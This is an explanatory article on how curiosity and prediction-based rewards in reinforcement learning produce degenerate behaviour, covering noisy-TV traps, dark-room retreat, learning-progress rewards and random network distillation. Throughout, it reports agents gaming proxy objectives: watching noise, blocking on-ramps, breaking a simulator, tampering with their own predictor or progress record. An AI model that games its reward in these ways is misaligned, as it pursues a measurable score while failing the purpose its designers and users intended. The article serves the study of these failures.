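# Degenerate solutions to compression-progress and curiosity objectives in artificial agents

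## Curiosity rewards and what counts as a degenerate solution

Artificial curiosity is a family of machine learning methods that reward a program for surprise, for learning, or for finding a shorter description of what it has observed. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, dates his first work of this kind to 1990. These methods are meant to make a program investigate an unfamiliar world when nobody is there to tell it whether it is doing well. But a formula computes the reward, and some behaviour scores well on the formula without being useful investigation. For example, a program might sit in front of a screen of static, or stay in a dark room where all its predictions come true. Roughly speaking, a degenerate solution is behaviour of this kind.

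### The reinforcement-learning loop

Most curiosity methods belong to reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent receives an observation (say, the current frame of a video game) and chooses an action (move left, jump). The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a new observation and a number, the reward. The rule that maps situations to actions, or to probabilities over actions, is the policy, written π. Training adjusts the policy so that the expected sum of rewards goes up. Researchers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ a little below 1, so the quantity to maximise is

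J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ],

where E is the average over everything that might happen when the agent follows π.

An extrinsic reward is a reward for a task outcome, such as a game score. If it arrives after almost every action, an agent that starts by acting at random soon learns which actions lead to a reward. In many tasks, however, rewards are sparse. The usual example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. According to *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019), ordinary exploration methods almost never reach a reward in such environments, so the agent has almost nothing to learn from.

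In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) placed an agent in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, starting in the room furthest from the goal. The agent could step forward, turn its view 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. With only this reward, the agent did not find the goal in any trial. When they added a second reward for observations the agent had failed to predict, it typically ended up reaching the goal every time.

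That second reward is an intrinsic reward: the agent computes it from its own predictions or learning, whatever its success at the task. The standard way to use one is to add it to the extrinsic reward,

r = r_ext + β·r_int,

where the weight β sets how much curiosity counts. According to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), practitioners typically fix β and tune it by hand, although the right balance can differ between tasks and between stages of training. In a side experiment on five Atari games with sparse rewards, Burda and colleagues simply set β to 0.01 without tuning, and the bonus improved the score in four of the five.

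Even an intrinsic reward weight as small as β = 0.01 can matter. Suppose reaching the goal gives a single reward of 1, and an object on the way gives one unit of intrinsic reward for every step the agent spends beside it. Without discounting, a hundred steps beside the object add as much to the agent's return as reaching the goal.

To compute r_int, the agent usually trains a predictor alongside its policy. The predictor forecasts the next observation and improves as the agent acts. Proposals differ in which feature of the predictor's performance they reward. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) surveys the main options, which are rare observations, prediction error, information gain (how far an observation shifts the agent's probabilities over hypotheses), learning progress (the fall in error that learning brings about)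 and compression progress (the bits saved when an improved compressor re-encodes the same history). Nearly all of these rewards change as the agent learns. For example, a reward for prediction error in a certain room shrinks as the predictor learns to predict what is there, whereas a reward for reaching the room stays the same on every visit.

### Prediction and code length

Bits are relevant here because predicting data and compressing them are nearly the same problem. A good code gives short codewords to events with high predicted probability and long ones to events with low predicted probability. The ideal length for an event with predicted probability p is −log₂ p bits.

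For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the ideal code length is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, for heads and −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.32 bits, for tails. The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits per toss. A code can't send 0.15 of a bit on its own, but it can approach the average by encoding tosses in groups. For pairs, a code can use 0 for heads-heads, 10 for heads-tails, 110 for tails-heads and 111 for tails-tails. Heads-heads comes up 81% of the time and takes one digit, so a pair takes 1.29 bits on average, or about 0.65 per toss. Longer groups bring the average down towards 0.47, and by Shannon's source coding theorem, no lossless code can average less.

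The encoding length depends on the predictor as well as on the coin. A predictor that assumes the coin is fair uses one bit per toss, or 1,000 bits for 1,000 tosses. Once it has learned that the coin lands heads 90% of the time, it can encode the same record in about 470 bits. If it had expected 90% tails instead, it would have used about 3 bits per toss, three times as many as recording the results without compression. Schmidhuber's larger example is Newton's law of gravity, a short piece of code that shortens the record of many falling apples.

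Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, turned actual predictors into compressors in this way. Chinchilla 70B, a large language model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their raw size, compared with 58.5% for the PNG image format. No compressor shrank random data. The general-purpose compressor gzip left it at full size, and the language model Llama 2 made it slightly longer.

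The description length of some data is the number of bits needed to encode them with a given compressor. Anyone who reports a description length has to state whether it includes the compressor itself. For example, Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but with the model's parameters included, the total was about fourteen times the size of the original text.

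The biased coin also shows the difference between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, which much of the later argument depends on. Learning the bias reduced the bits needed per toss from 1 to 0.47. The 0.53 bits saved were epistemic uncertainty, which came from not knowing the bias and which more data could remove. The remaining 0.47 bits are aleatoric uncertainty, which no amount of data removes. With a fair coin and a predictor that starts at fifty-fifty, the whole bit is aleatoric from the first toss. A reward for raw surprise counts both kinds equally. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes what a designer would want instead, a reward that separates the two and fades to zero once the agent understands its surroundings.

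In practice, whether a process looks orderly or random depends on the agent. Burda and colleagues point out that a weak learning algorithm, a model class that is too limited, or a partial view of the environment can make an orderly process look random, and this affects the agent's rewards in the same way as real randomness.

### Defining a degenerate solution

Nobody knows how to write "understand the world" as a reward function. Designers instead choose a proxy objective they can compute and hope that pursuing it brings the intended result. If U(π) is how well policy π does on the proxy and V(π) is how well it does on the intended objective, a degenerate solution is roughly a policy with high U and low V. The general term for this in reinforcement learning is reward hacking, and two attempts to define it clarify what "high" and "low" have to mean.

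Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of objectives hackable if one policy scores higher than another on the first objective but lower on the second. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. The definition is strict, since they prove that over the set of all stochastic policies, two objectives are unhackable only if they are equivalent or one of them is constant. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that knowing a proxy is hackable is not enough to tell whether the policy it produces is harmful or beneficial.

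*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving that the designer had in mind. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, since otherwise any objective could count as a proxy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In one test, a few self-driving cars in simulated traffic learn to maximise average speed, which normally goes with short journeys. The cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely. The true score, based on total commuting time, is about 25 times worse than under the base policy.

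The same threshold carries over to curiosity, though the adaptation is not theirs. Let π₀ be an ordinary explorer that moves around, meets new things and learns from them. A policy π is a degenerate solution, relative to π₀, if

U(π) > U(π₀) and V(π) < V(π₀).

A degenerate solution earns more curiosity reward than an ordinary explorer but achieves less of what the reward was meant to promote. In the worst cases, V(π), which measures how well the policy π achieves that purpose, is close to zero.

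Curiosity looks like a reasonable proxy for task reward under ordinary conditions. Burda and colleagues trained agents on 48 Atari games using prediction error as the only reward, with no access to the score, and then checked the scores. The curious agents beat random play in 75% of the games with one way of encoding the screen and in 70% with another. The researchers suggest that game designers are good at arranging novelty so that it leads players through the task. The agents did poorly in some games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*. The correlation between curiosity and score is therefore partial, and it comes from environments that people designed to reward exploration.

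V can also be low because the agent has not finished learning. For example, an agent rewarded for learning progress may linger beside a noise source while its estimate of its own progress is still unreliable. With more data, the estimate drops to zero and the agent leaves. Its U was never high in the long run, so the fault was in the training. An agent rewarded for prediction error has no such reason to leave, because the noise keeps producing reward however well the agent learns. That is a fault in the objective, and a better learner would only find the noise sooner. A rough way to distinguish the two cases is to train for longer, or with a stronger algorithm, and see whether the behaviour goes away.

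An agent that behaves well may simply not have found the degenerate policy yet. Skalse and colleagues stress that reinforcement learning often settles on policies that are far from optimal for their proxy reward, and that better optimisation can change behaviour abruptly. They cite a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel and so far exceeded earlier scores that it broke the simulator. They also describe cases where the proxy and true rewards rise together at first, and then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. Experiments show only what a particular learner did with a particular amount of training, so establishing what an optimal policy would do requires a proof, or at least an argument from the formula.

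### Curiosity as a means and as the whole purpose

What V stands for depends on why the agent is curious at all, and two quite different answers often go by the same name.

In the first use, curiosity is an exploration bonus, and r_int helps the agent find a task reward that is hard to reach. V is then the extrinsic return, which anyone can measure. A flaw in the bonus mostly slows learning. When Burda and colleagues put a television with randomly changing channels in their maze, learning slowed drastically, but with long enough training some agents still came to reach the goal consistently. A bonus that never fades, however, also changes the agent's objective. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, note that the policy that maximises the combined reward need not be the best one for the task.

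In the second use there is no task, and the agent has only the curiosity reward. Burda and colleagues also studied this, across 54 environments. In two-player *Pong*, curious agents controlled both paddles, and the rallies grew longer until the game emulator malfunctioned. It is hard to say whether this was a success, because nobody had specified what the agents were supposed to accomplish. Long rallies take skill, but winning means nothing when the same system plays both sides. A pure curiosity objective leaves V to the judgement of whoever looks at the result. If such an agent settles on watching static, that is the final outcome, because it has no further goal to reach.

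In his 2008 paper, Schmidhuber treats curiosity both as a means to external reward and as a goal in itself. He argues that curiosity generally helps agents with limited computing power and rare external rewards, assuming that a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks. He acknowledges that this leaves out the possibility of harmful curiosity. He also describes how an agent seeks compression progress for its own sake when it has no external reward in view. Evidence that curiosity helps agents gain external rewards does not automatically show that it works as a goal in itself.

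The failures that researchers have observed, proved or imagined fall into five kinds:

- Attraction to noise: an agent that earns reward for surprise stays with a source of unlearnable randomness, which researchers call a noisy TV.
- Retreat to the predictable: an agent that earns reward for accurate forecasts looks for a place where nothing happens.
- Manufactured learnable data: an agent produces its own supply of patterns to discover, for instance with a device that encrypts simple data and later reveals the key.
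- Corrupted measurement: an agent interferes with its senses, its predictor or the record of its progress, and the reward rises without any corresponding gain in knowledge.
- Real learning about worthless things: the measurement is sound and the agent does learn, but about matters of no value to anyone.

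## Rewarding high or low prediction error: agents that watch noise or stay in the dark

The simplest curiosity reward is an agent's error in predicting its next observation. Reversing the sign rewards accurate prediction instead. In theory, the first reward leads an agent to watch noise, and the second leads it to stay in a dark room. Researchers have trained agents with both rewards, and the agents' behavior depended heavily on their environment.

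### Paying for errors

In Schmidhuber's 1990 scheme, a recurrent neural network predicted the agent's next sensory inputs from the whole history of inputs and actions. A controller chose the actions and received a curiosity reward proportional to the network's error. Schmidhuber presented the idea in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), at a conference on the simulation of adaptive behaviour. The scheme assumed that the network would improve wherever its error was high, which Schmidhuber later called optimistic.

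Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give an example where the assumption fails. An agent with a camera watches leaves moving in a breeze. Each leaf's position in the next image is extremely hard to predict, so an agent rewarded for errors in its pixel predictions stays curious about the leaves indefinitely, although they are irrelevant to anything it does. They proposed that the agent predict a description of the scene instead of its pixels. The description should cover only what the agent controls and what can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else.

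Their intrinsic curiosity module learns such a description with three neural networks. An encoder φ turns each observation s into a list of numbers φ(s), the features. An inverse model looks at the features before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took. The encoder and the inverse model train together, so the encoder has a reason to keep whatever helps to identify the action and no reason to keep the leaves. A forward model then takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features, φ̂(s_{t+1}). The reward is the error of that prediction,

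r_t = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²,

where η is a scaling factor and the squared bars mean the sum of the squared differences between the two lists.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a nine-room maze built on the video game *Doom*, where the only task reward was for finding a vest. They replaced 40% of the agent's image with white noise. The agent with the module still achieved a perfect score. A version that predicted pixels did badly, although it had solved the same maze without the noise. They also gave agents random rewards in place of the curiosity reward. None of those agents found the vest, so a fluctuating reward was not enough to produce the benefit.

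The noise in this test filled a fixed part of the image whatever the agent did. If one of the agent's actions triggered the noise instead, the features would have to carry some information about the noise for the inverse model to tell that action from the others. The module would then have no obvious way to keep the noise out of the reward.

### Why the best policy looks for randomness

Burda and colleagues write the reward for prediction error in a more general form, as the surprisal of the next observation:

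r_t = −log p(φ(x_{t+1}) | x_t, a_t).

Here x_t is the current observation, a_t the action, and p the probability that the agent's predictor assigned to what happened. If the logarithm is base 2, this is the ideal code length in bits.

The average reward follows from a standard identity in information theory. Let P(y) be the true probability of each possible next observation y, and q(y) the probability in the agent's forecast. Then

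E[r] = −Σ P(y) · log₂ q(y) = H(P) + KL(P‖q).

H(P) is the entropy of the transition, the aleatoric part of the surprise. KL(P‖q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the extra surprise from a wrong forecast. Learning reduces the KL term. Once the model is perfect, that term is zero and the expected reward equals the entropy. The agent then gets the most reward by going wherever the next observation is most random.

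Suppose an agent can either roll a fair eight-sided die or look down a corridor. It already knows the die is fair, so each outcome has probability 1/8 and every roll gives a reward of 3 bits. The corridor always shows the same view, but the agent initially thinks it could show any of eight. Its predictor starts with a count of one for each view and adds one to a view's count each time that view appears, so on the nth visit it gives the correct view a probability of n/(n + 7).

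| Visit | Probability of the correct view | Reward from the corridor (bits) | Reward from the die (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 3.00 | 3 |
| 2 | 2/9 | 2.17 | 3 |
| 3 | 3/10 | 1.74 | 3 |
| 10 | 10/17 | 0.77 | 3 |
| 100 | 100/107 | 0.10 | 3 |

Over a hundred visits, the agent gets about 35 bits of reward in total from the corridor and 300 from the die. Adding more corridors would help for a while. If each new one had sixteen equally likely views, its first visit would give 4 bits, compared with 3 for a visit to the die, so the agent would do better to look down each corridor once before settling at the die. But a finite building has a limited number of corridors, and the die would still give 3 bits per visit after the agent had seen them all.

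A curious agent with no source of randomness to watch may run out of reward. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* with curiosity alone and moved it to the third level, where its average distance score was about 319. After they trained it further on the third level, again with curiosity alone, the score fell to about 98. They suggest that the agent could not get past a difficult spot and could already predict everything before it, so it received almost no reward and its policy slowly degraded.

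Which source is "most random" depends on how the designer measures error. Burda and colleagues, like Pathak and colleagues, used squared error in practice. Under squared error, the best forecast is the average outcome, and the reward that remains after learning is the variance. Ranking sources by variance can reverse their order under the logarithmic reward, which depends on entropy. Suppose a coin shows 0 or 10 with equal probability, and a fair die shows the numbers 1 to 8. The coin has 1 bit of entropy and a variance of 25, while the die has 3 bits of entropy and a variance of 5.25. An agent therefore settles on the die under the logarithmic reward and on the coin under squared error, and it can't learn to predict either one.

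The identity also explains why Burda and colleagues expect a poor predictor to cause the same trouble as real randomness. The divergence term goes to zero only if the predictor can learn the true probabilities. If training gets stuck, or if no setting of the network fits the process, part of that term remains and adds reward at every step, as entropy does. A screen showing successive digits of π could have this effect. Schmidhuber uses π as an example of data that look random although a very short program generates them. A predictor that only learns statistics from a limited window of past digits can do no better than guess, so each digit gives the agent a reward of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, for as long as it watches.

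Partial observability contributes to the entropy term instead. Once an eight-sided die has landed under a cup, the result is no longer random. But an agent that can't see through the cup still faces eight possibilities, so lifting the cup gives it a reward of 3 bits.

### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues did not see agents get distracted by noise in their game experiments, so they built an environment to show the effect. They reused their nine-room maze, kept both the goal reward and the curiosity reward, and added a television. The agent had an extra action that switched the television to a random channel, so it could produce surprises without moving.

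They compared agents in the maze with and without the television, using two kinds of features. One kind came from an inverse model, as in the intrinsic curiosity module, and the other came from an encoder with fixed random weights. The television slowed learning drastically with both kinds. Pathak and colleagues had designed the inverse-model features to filter out irrelevant noise, but these features did not prevent the slowdown, as one would expect when one of the agent's actions controls the screen.

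Some agents recovered with long training, probably because of the goal reward, though the experiment did not isolate its effect. An agent that has reached the goal a few times by chance has a reason to return, and a large enough goal reward can outweigh the reward for watching the television. The study's curves average only three runs by default, so it is hard to say how common these recoveries are.

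Burda and colleagues report slow learning with occasional success, but some later accounts make the result sound stronger. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), for example, write in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* that the agent learned to switch channels forever instead of moving. The entropy argument predicts this behavior for an agent with no other reward.

### Agents that procrastinate

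Savinov and colleagues' own experiments give better evidence of an agent getting stuck. They used the intrinsic curiosity module as a baseline for their new method in randomly generated three-dimensional mazes. During each two-minute episode, the agent earned 10 points every time it reached the goal, then restarted elsewhere in the maze. The simulator's standard actions include firing a gadget, which was useless for finding the goal.

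The surprise-driven agent fired the gadget until it ran out of ammunition. In *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, Savinov and Lillicrap (2018) describe it as tagging the walls when it should have been searching the maze, and compare this to procrastination. They add that the marks were predictable in principle, but that predicting them apparently took more physics than the agent could learn. A weak predictor therefore created the same trap here as a television showing random images. The trap was unintentional, since Savinov and colleagues used the simulator's usual actions and did not look for ones that would break the baseline.

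Despite this habit, the bonus may still have helped when there was a goal to find. In mazes where the agent always started well away from the goal, surprise-driven agents averaged 11.2 points and agents without a curiosity bonus averaged 8.6, but scores varied so much between runs that the difference may mean little. The new method, which rewards an agent for observations many steps away from anything in its recent memory, averaged 24.7.

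When Savinov and colleagues removed the goal reward and measured how much of the maze each agent covered, however, the curiosity reward made the surprise-driven agents explore less than agents with no reward. Averaged over 30 runs, the surprise-driven agents scored 72, while agents with no curiosity bonus, which had nothing to learn from in this test, scored 191. Agents with the new method scored 475.

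Removing the firing action hardly helped. The surprise-driven agents then scored 87, while agents without a bonus scored 217. Based on videos, Savinov and colleagues suspect that the surprise-driven agents were getting stuck close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view most and so still produces surprise.

The training curves are more informative than the final scores because they show that the area covered by the surprise-driven agents rose for a while and then fell. This suggests a fault in the objective rather than too little training.

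Savinov and colleagues first checked their version of the module in a fixed *Doom* maze, where the agent could only move forward and turn. By the end of training, the agent reached the goal every time. This is evidence that the baseline was not weak, even though they had a rival method to promote. The same reward worked well when the agent could find surprises only by walking somewhere.

### The dark room

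Rewarding accurate predictions removes the attraction to noise. If the reward is log₂ q(y) instead of −log₂ q(y), its average is −H(P) − KL(P‖q), which is at most zero. The die now gives a reward of −3 bits per roll. The corridor gives −3 bits on the first visit, −2.17 on the second, and almost zero by the hundredth. In a room where nothing ever changes, the reward soon reaches zero, the highest possible average, so the agent has an incentive to find such a room and stay in it.

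This is the dark-room problem, best known as an objection to the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of the brain. According to the principle, living things act to minimise free energy, an upper bound on surprise. Critics asked why animals do not then find a dark corner and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the argument as a conversation between an information theorist (Chris Thornton), a physicist (Friston) and a philosopher (Andy Clark).

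Thornton argues that the theory that agents act to reduce surprise faces a dilemma, because surprise depends on the probabilities an agent assigns. If these are just the frequencies of its raw sensory data, the agent can best reduce surprise by shutting out the data or sitting in the dark. If the agent may interpret the data in any way, the dark room is no longer a problem, but almost any behaviour then counts as reducing surprise and the theory becomes true by definition.

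Friston replies that surprise is always relative to a model m, which includes everything that evolution and development have built into the agent. Observations in a dark room have low entropy, H(s), because they hardly vary, but the agent minimises its average surprise given the model, H(s|m). An animal that expects a rich and changing world would find the dark room very surprising and would leave, while animals that live in caves have models that lead them to expect darkness. Friston accepts that this is circular ("Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist") and compares it to natural selection, in which survivors are fit because they survived.

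Built-in expectations can keep an agent out of a dark room without giving it a reason to explore. Suppose an agent's fixed model gives a 60% probability to being in a meadow, 39% to a forest and 1% to a dark room. Each step then produces 0.74 bits of surprise in the meadow, 1.36 in the forest and 6.64 in the dark room. The agent therefore avoids the dark room, as Friston says. But it would average about 1.04 bits a step if it divided its time in the proportions it expects, and only 0.74 if it never left the meadow. To get the agent moving, the model has to cover whole sequences of observations and make staying put improbable. Friston says that the models must include this kind of wandering.

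The expectations also have to resist learning. Suppose the agent's beliefs carry the weight of 100 past observations, only one of them dark, and that it updates them by counting. The first step in the dark brings 6.64 bits of surprise, but after 98 steps the agent gives darkness a probability of one half. Over a thousand steps in the dark, the surprise totals about 475 bits. If each step outside brings one bit of surprise that learning can't remove, a thousand steps there total 1,000 bits. Total surprise is lower in the dark room after about 330 steps, so an agent that minimizes it over a longer horizon will choose the dark.

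For animals, the reply is convincing on both counts, since hunger and thirst do not wear off with familiarity. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives avoiding low blood sugar and dehydration as examples of such innate expectations, and treats the dark-room problem as a misunderstanding of the word "surprise". *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* puts preferences into the model explicitly, so that a human would avoid a long stay in the dark and a bat might not. Sun and Firestone raised the problem again in a 2020 journal article, and Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied to them the same year in *Controlled optimism*.

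Evolution does not supply an artificial agent's model, so a designer has to decide what the agent should expect. An expectation of being well fed that no experience can change has the same effect as a reward for eating. In the dialogue by Friston and colleagues, Clark worries that the principle of minimising surprise is compatible with a very large range of lifestyles, so it leaves most of the explanation to the details of the model. His worry applies with more force to artificial agents, because the designer would have to work out those details and could not derive them from minimising surprise alone.

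### Agents trained to avoid surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents to minimise surprise in surroundings that would not stay still. The reward for reaching a state s_t was

r(s_t) = log p_θ(s_t),

where p_θ is a running estimate of how often the agent has been in each kind of state during the current episode. After every step the estimate takes in the new state. The policy receives the estimate as an input, so the agent can learn to act with an eye to how its own expectations will change.

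This reward is stricter than a reward for predicting the next step because the agent has to keep its states similar, not just follow a regular routine. For example, if an agent walks round a loop of eight rooms in a fixed order, a model that has learned the order predicts each next room without error. But an estimate of how often the agent is in each room gives every room a probability of 1/8, so the surprise at each step is still 3 bits.

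In *Tetris*, blocks keep falling and the board fills up unless the player clears rows. The surprise-minimising agent learned to play almost perfectly and stopped losing, without receiving any reward for the game. In a *Doom* scenario with enemies throwing fireballs, it learned to dodge. A simulated humanoid that started sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself against the ground at the edge.

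For comparison, Berseth and colleagues trained agents to seek surprise, using the intrinsic curiosity module and a related method. In *Tetris*, these agents built increasingly varied patterns of blocks and their scores got worse. The humanoids jumped off the cliff. But in the games that Burda and colleagues studied, curious agents tended to avoid dying, because death sent them back to a familiar starting point. Whether a surprise-seeking agent avoids dying therefore depends on how predictable the result is.

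Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that the good results with surprise minimisation depend on the choice of environment. In a static environment, their method may find a trivial way to keep entropy low. They compared novelty-seeking and surprise-minimising agents with random play. In *Tetris*, seeking novelty raised the entropy of the agent's states by only 1.5, whereas minimising surprise lowered it by 11.9. Random play was already nearly as disordered as the novelty-seeking agent, while keeping order took skill. In the Atari game *Berzerk*, seeking novelty raised entropy by 17.2 and minimising surprise lowered it by only 2.9, so random play was already nearly as orderly as the surprise-minimising agent. They expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games for this reason.

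Strictly speaking, then, these agents do not refute the dark-room argument. In one test, enemies chase the agent through a house with a safe room that they can't enter. The doors on the way are in different places each time, so looking for them means more surprise at first. With an added bonus for exploration, the agent learned to accept this and reach the safe room, but without the bonus it did not explore enough to get there. The safe room is a dark room that happens to be where the designers wanted the agent to go. If the *Tetris* agent had had a pause button, pressing it would have kept the board perfectly predictable with no skill. This is a thought experiment, but it follows directly from the reward.

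Berseth and colleagues ran another experiment that comes close to testing Friston's reply. They loaded the agent's estimate in advance with pictures of a *Tetris* board, one with a box pattern and one with a checkerboard, and the agent then placed its blocks to reproduce the pattern. Built-in expectations can therefore direct a surprise-minimising agent, but here they worked as a goal that the researchers had set.

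### Two kinds of boring data

In 2008, Schmidhuber compared an agent that stays in the dark with one that watches a screen of white noise. The first agent's history soon becomes perfectly predictable, while the second agent can never compress its history. He calls both situations boring because neither leaves the agent anything to discover, yet a reward for prediction error favors watching the noise and a reward for accuracy favors staying in the dark.

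In the earlier example, the die takes 3 bits to encode on the first roll and still takes 3 bits on the hundredth. Once the agent knows the dark room, encoding it always takes 0 bits. Only the corridor's encoding length changes, falling from 3 bits to 0.1 because the agent learns. Schmidhuber's follow-up work in 1991 therefore rewarded the predictor's improvement instead of its error.

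## Rewarding learning progress: how noise is filtered out and what still gets through

A reward for improvement stops when the predictor stops improving, even if its errors are still large. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) proposed such a reward partly to keep agents away from noise. Its other reason was that an agent rewarded for errors can't tell easy regularities from hard ones, so it has no way to learn the easy ones first.

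### From error to improvement

The 1991 agent has a second network beside its predictor, called the confidence module. This network learns how large an error to expect from the predictor in each situation x. If C(x) is its estimate, the reward is

r_t = C_before(x_t) − C_after(x_t),

which is the fall in expected error after the agent has learned from the latest observation. If the estimate rises, the reward is negative.

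The table compares two earlier examples, the corridor that always shows the same one of eight possible views and the eight-sided die that the agent already knows to be fair. The error is the surprise in bits, and the reward is the error before learning from a visit minus the error afterwards.

| Visit | Corridor: error before | Error after | Reward | Die: error before | Error after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
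| 1 | 3.00 | 2.17 | 0.83 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.17 | 1.74 | 0.43 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.74 | 1.46 | 0.28 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The corridor's rewards add up to the total fall in error, so they cannot exceed the 3 bits of surprise on the first visit. The die gives no reward because its error never changes.

This works for the die only because the agent has stopped adjusting its forecast. Suppose instead that it applies the corridor's counting rule to the die, starting from the correct forecast of 1/8 for each number. After it rolls a five, the rule raises the probability of a five to 2/9 and lowers the others to 1/9. If the agent measures its progress on the roll it has just learned from, the surprise falls from 3 bits to 2.17, and it receives a reward of 0.83 bits, as on the first visit to the corridor. Yet its forecast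 for the next roll is slightly worse, with average surprise up from 3 bits to 3.04. By the hundredth roll, if the earlier rolls were evenly spread, this false progress is still about 0.09 bits, roughly a hundred times the progress on the hundredth visit to the corridor.

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) criticise the version of Schmidhuber's reward in which the agent compares its error on one transition before and after training on it, because a single sample gives a noisy estimate. They still expect the reward for noise to fade as training proceeds, but a simple case that they do not discuss suggests otherwise. If a predictor moves a fixed fraction α of the way towards each observation, its error on that observation falls from e to (1 − α)e. The reward is then αe, which is the older reward for error multiplied by a constant, so noise keeps producing it. Schmidhuber's confidence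 module avoids this by averaging over many visits, so its estimate of the error at a noise source settles and later fluctuations cancel out.

Schmidhuber tested the idea in a world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others deterministic. The predictor's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

### Rewarding information gain

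Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, measured learning by how far an observation shifts the agent's probabilities. For each state and action, the agent counts how often each next state k has followed and divides by the number of trials c, which gives an estimate p_k. One more trial changes the estimates to p′_k. One version of the reward is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new estimates and the old,

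r = Σ p′_k · ln(p′_k / p_k),

leaving out any state with an estimate of zero. They also tried the sum of the absolute changes, Σ |p′_k − p_k|, and the change in entropy.

In the first test world, nine of the ten states were fully predictable. In the tenth, every action led to each of the ten states with equal probability. The agent learned to reach the random state as fast as it could, which was the intended behaviour because only that state had statistics left to learn. It took a while to discover this. After 1,024 trials, its model was much worse than one built by random exploration, but after 262,144 trials, its error was about a third of random exploration's. In a world of 100 states, the curious agent needed 26 million trials to get close to the full information content, and random exploration needed about 1.6 billion.

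An information-gain reward therefore draws an agent towards noise at first, and how soon the agent leaves depends on the formula. The rewards shrink at different rates on average, although Storck and colleagues describe all their versions as shrinking in proportion to 1/c and expect the choice to make little difference. For ten equally likely next states, the absolute changes average about 1.8/c, while the divergence averages about 4.5/c². Between the hundredth trial and the ten-thousandth, the reward based on absolute changes adds about 8.3 to the agent's total, and the one based on divergence adds less than 0.05. The total from absolute changes also has no upper limit, so an agent with that reward and nothing left to learn elsewhere would stay at the random state for good, collecting smaller and smaller amounts.

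### Noise that is present and noise the agent can switch on

Neither of these early worlds had images. Counting outcomes is impossible when the agent hardly ever sees the same screen twice, so researchers have tried several substitutes for measuring learning directly. How well a substitute filters out noise depends partly on how the noise reaches the agent.

If static covers the same part of every image, it adds the same average amount to the reward for prediction error whatever the agent does, so the best policy stays the same. If static covers one wall of a room, the agent can raise its reward by standing in front of that wall. If an action produces the static, as with the television in the maze, the agent can do so without moving.

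Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that "sticky actions", a popular way of adding randomness to Atari games, don't test whether a curious agent gets trapped by noise. The game sometimes ignores the agent's choice and repeats its previous action. Because the chance of a repeat doesn't depend on the policy, they conclude that an agent can't trap itself by seeking out this randomness.

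In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues describe an agent rewarded for prediction error that ended up moving back and forth between two rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent's steps sometimes repeat at random, and at the doorway one repeated step determines which room appears on the next screen. The agent can't control how often steps repeat, but it can choose to stand where a repeat changes the next screen most.

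### Predicting a random network

Burda and colleagues proposed a substitute that avoids predicting the future. They take a neural network f with random weights and never train it. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce its output for each observation x that the agent encounters. The reward is the remaining error,

r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The error is large for observations unlike those in the training data, so it measures novelty. Only errors due to a lack of data are useful to a curious agent. Burda and colleagues argue that their method removes errors due to randomness, because f always gives the same output for the same input, and errors due to a model too limited to represent the answer, because f̂ can be a network able to represent f. They thought measuring improvement directly would take too much computation at scale.

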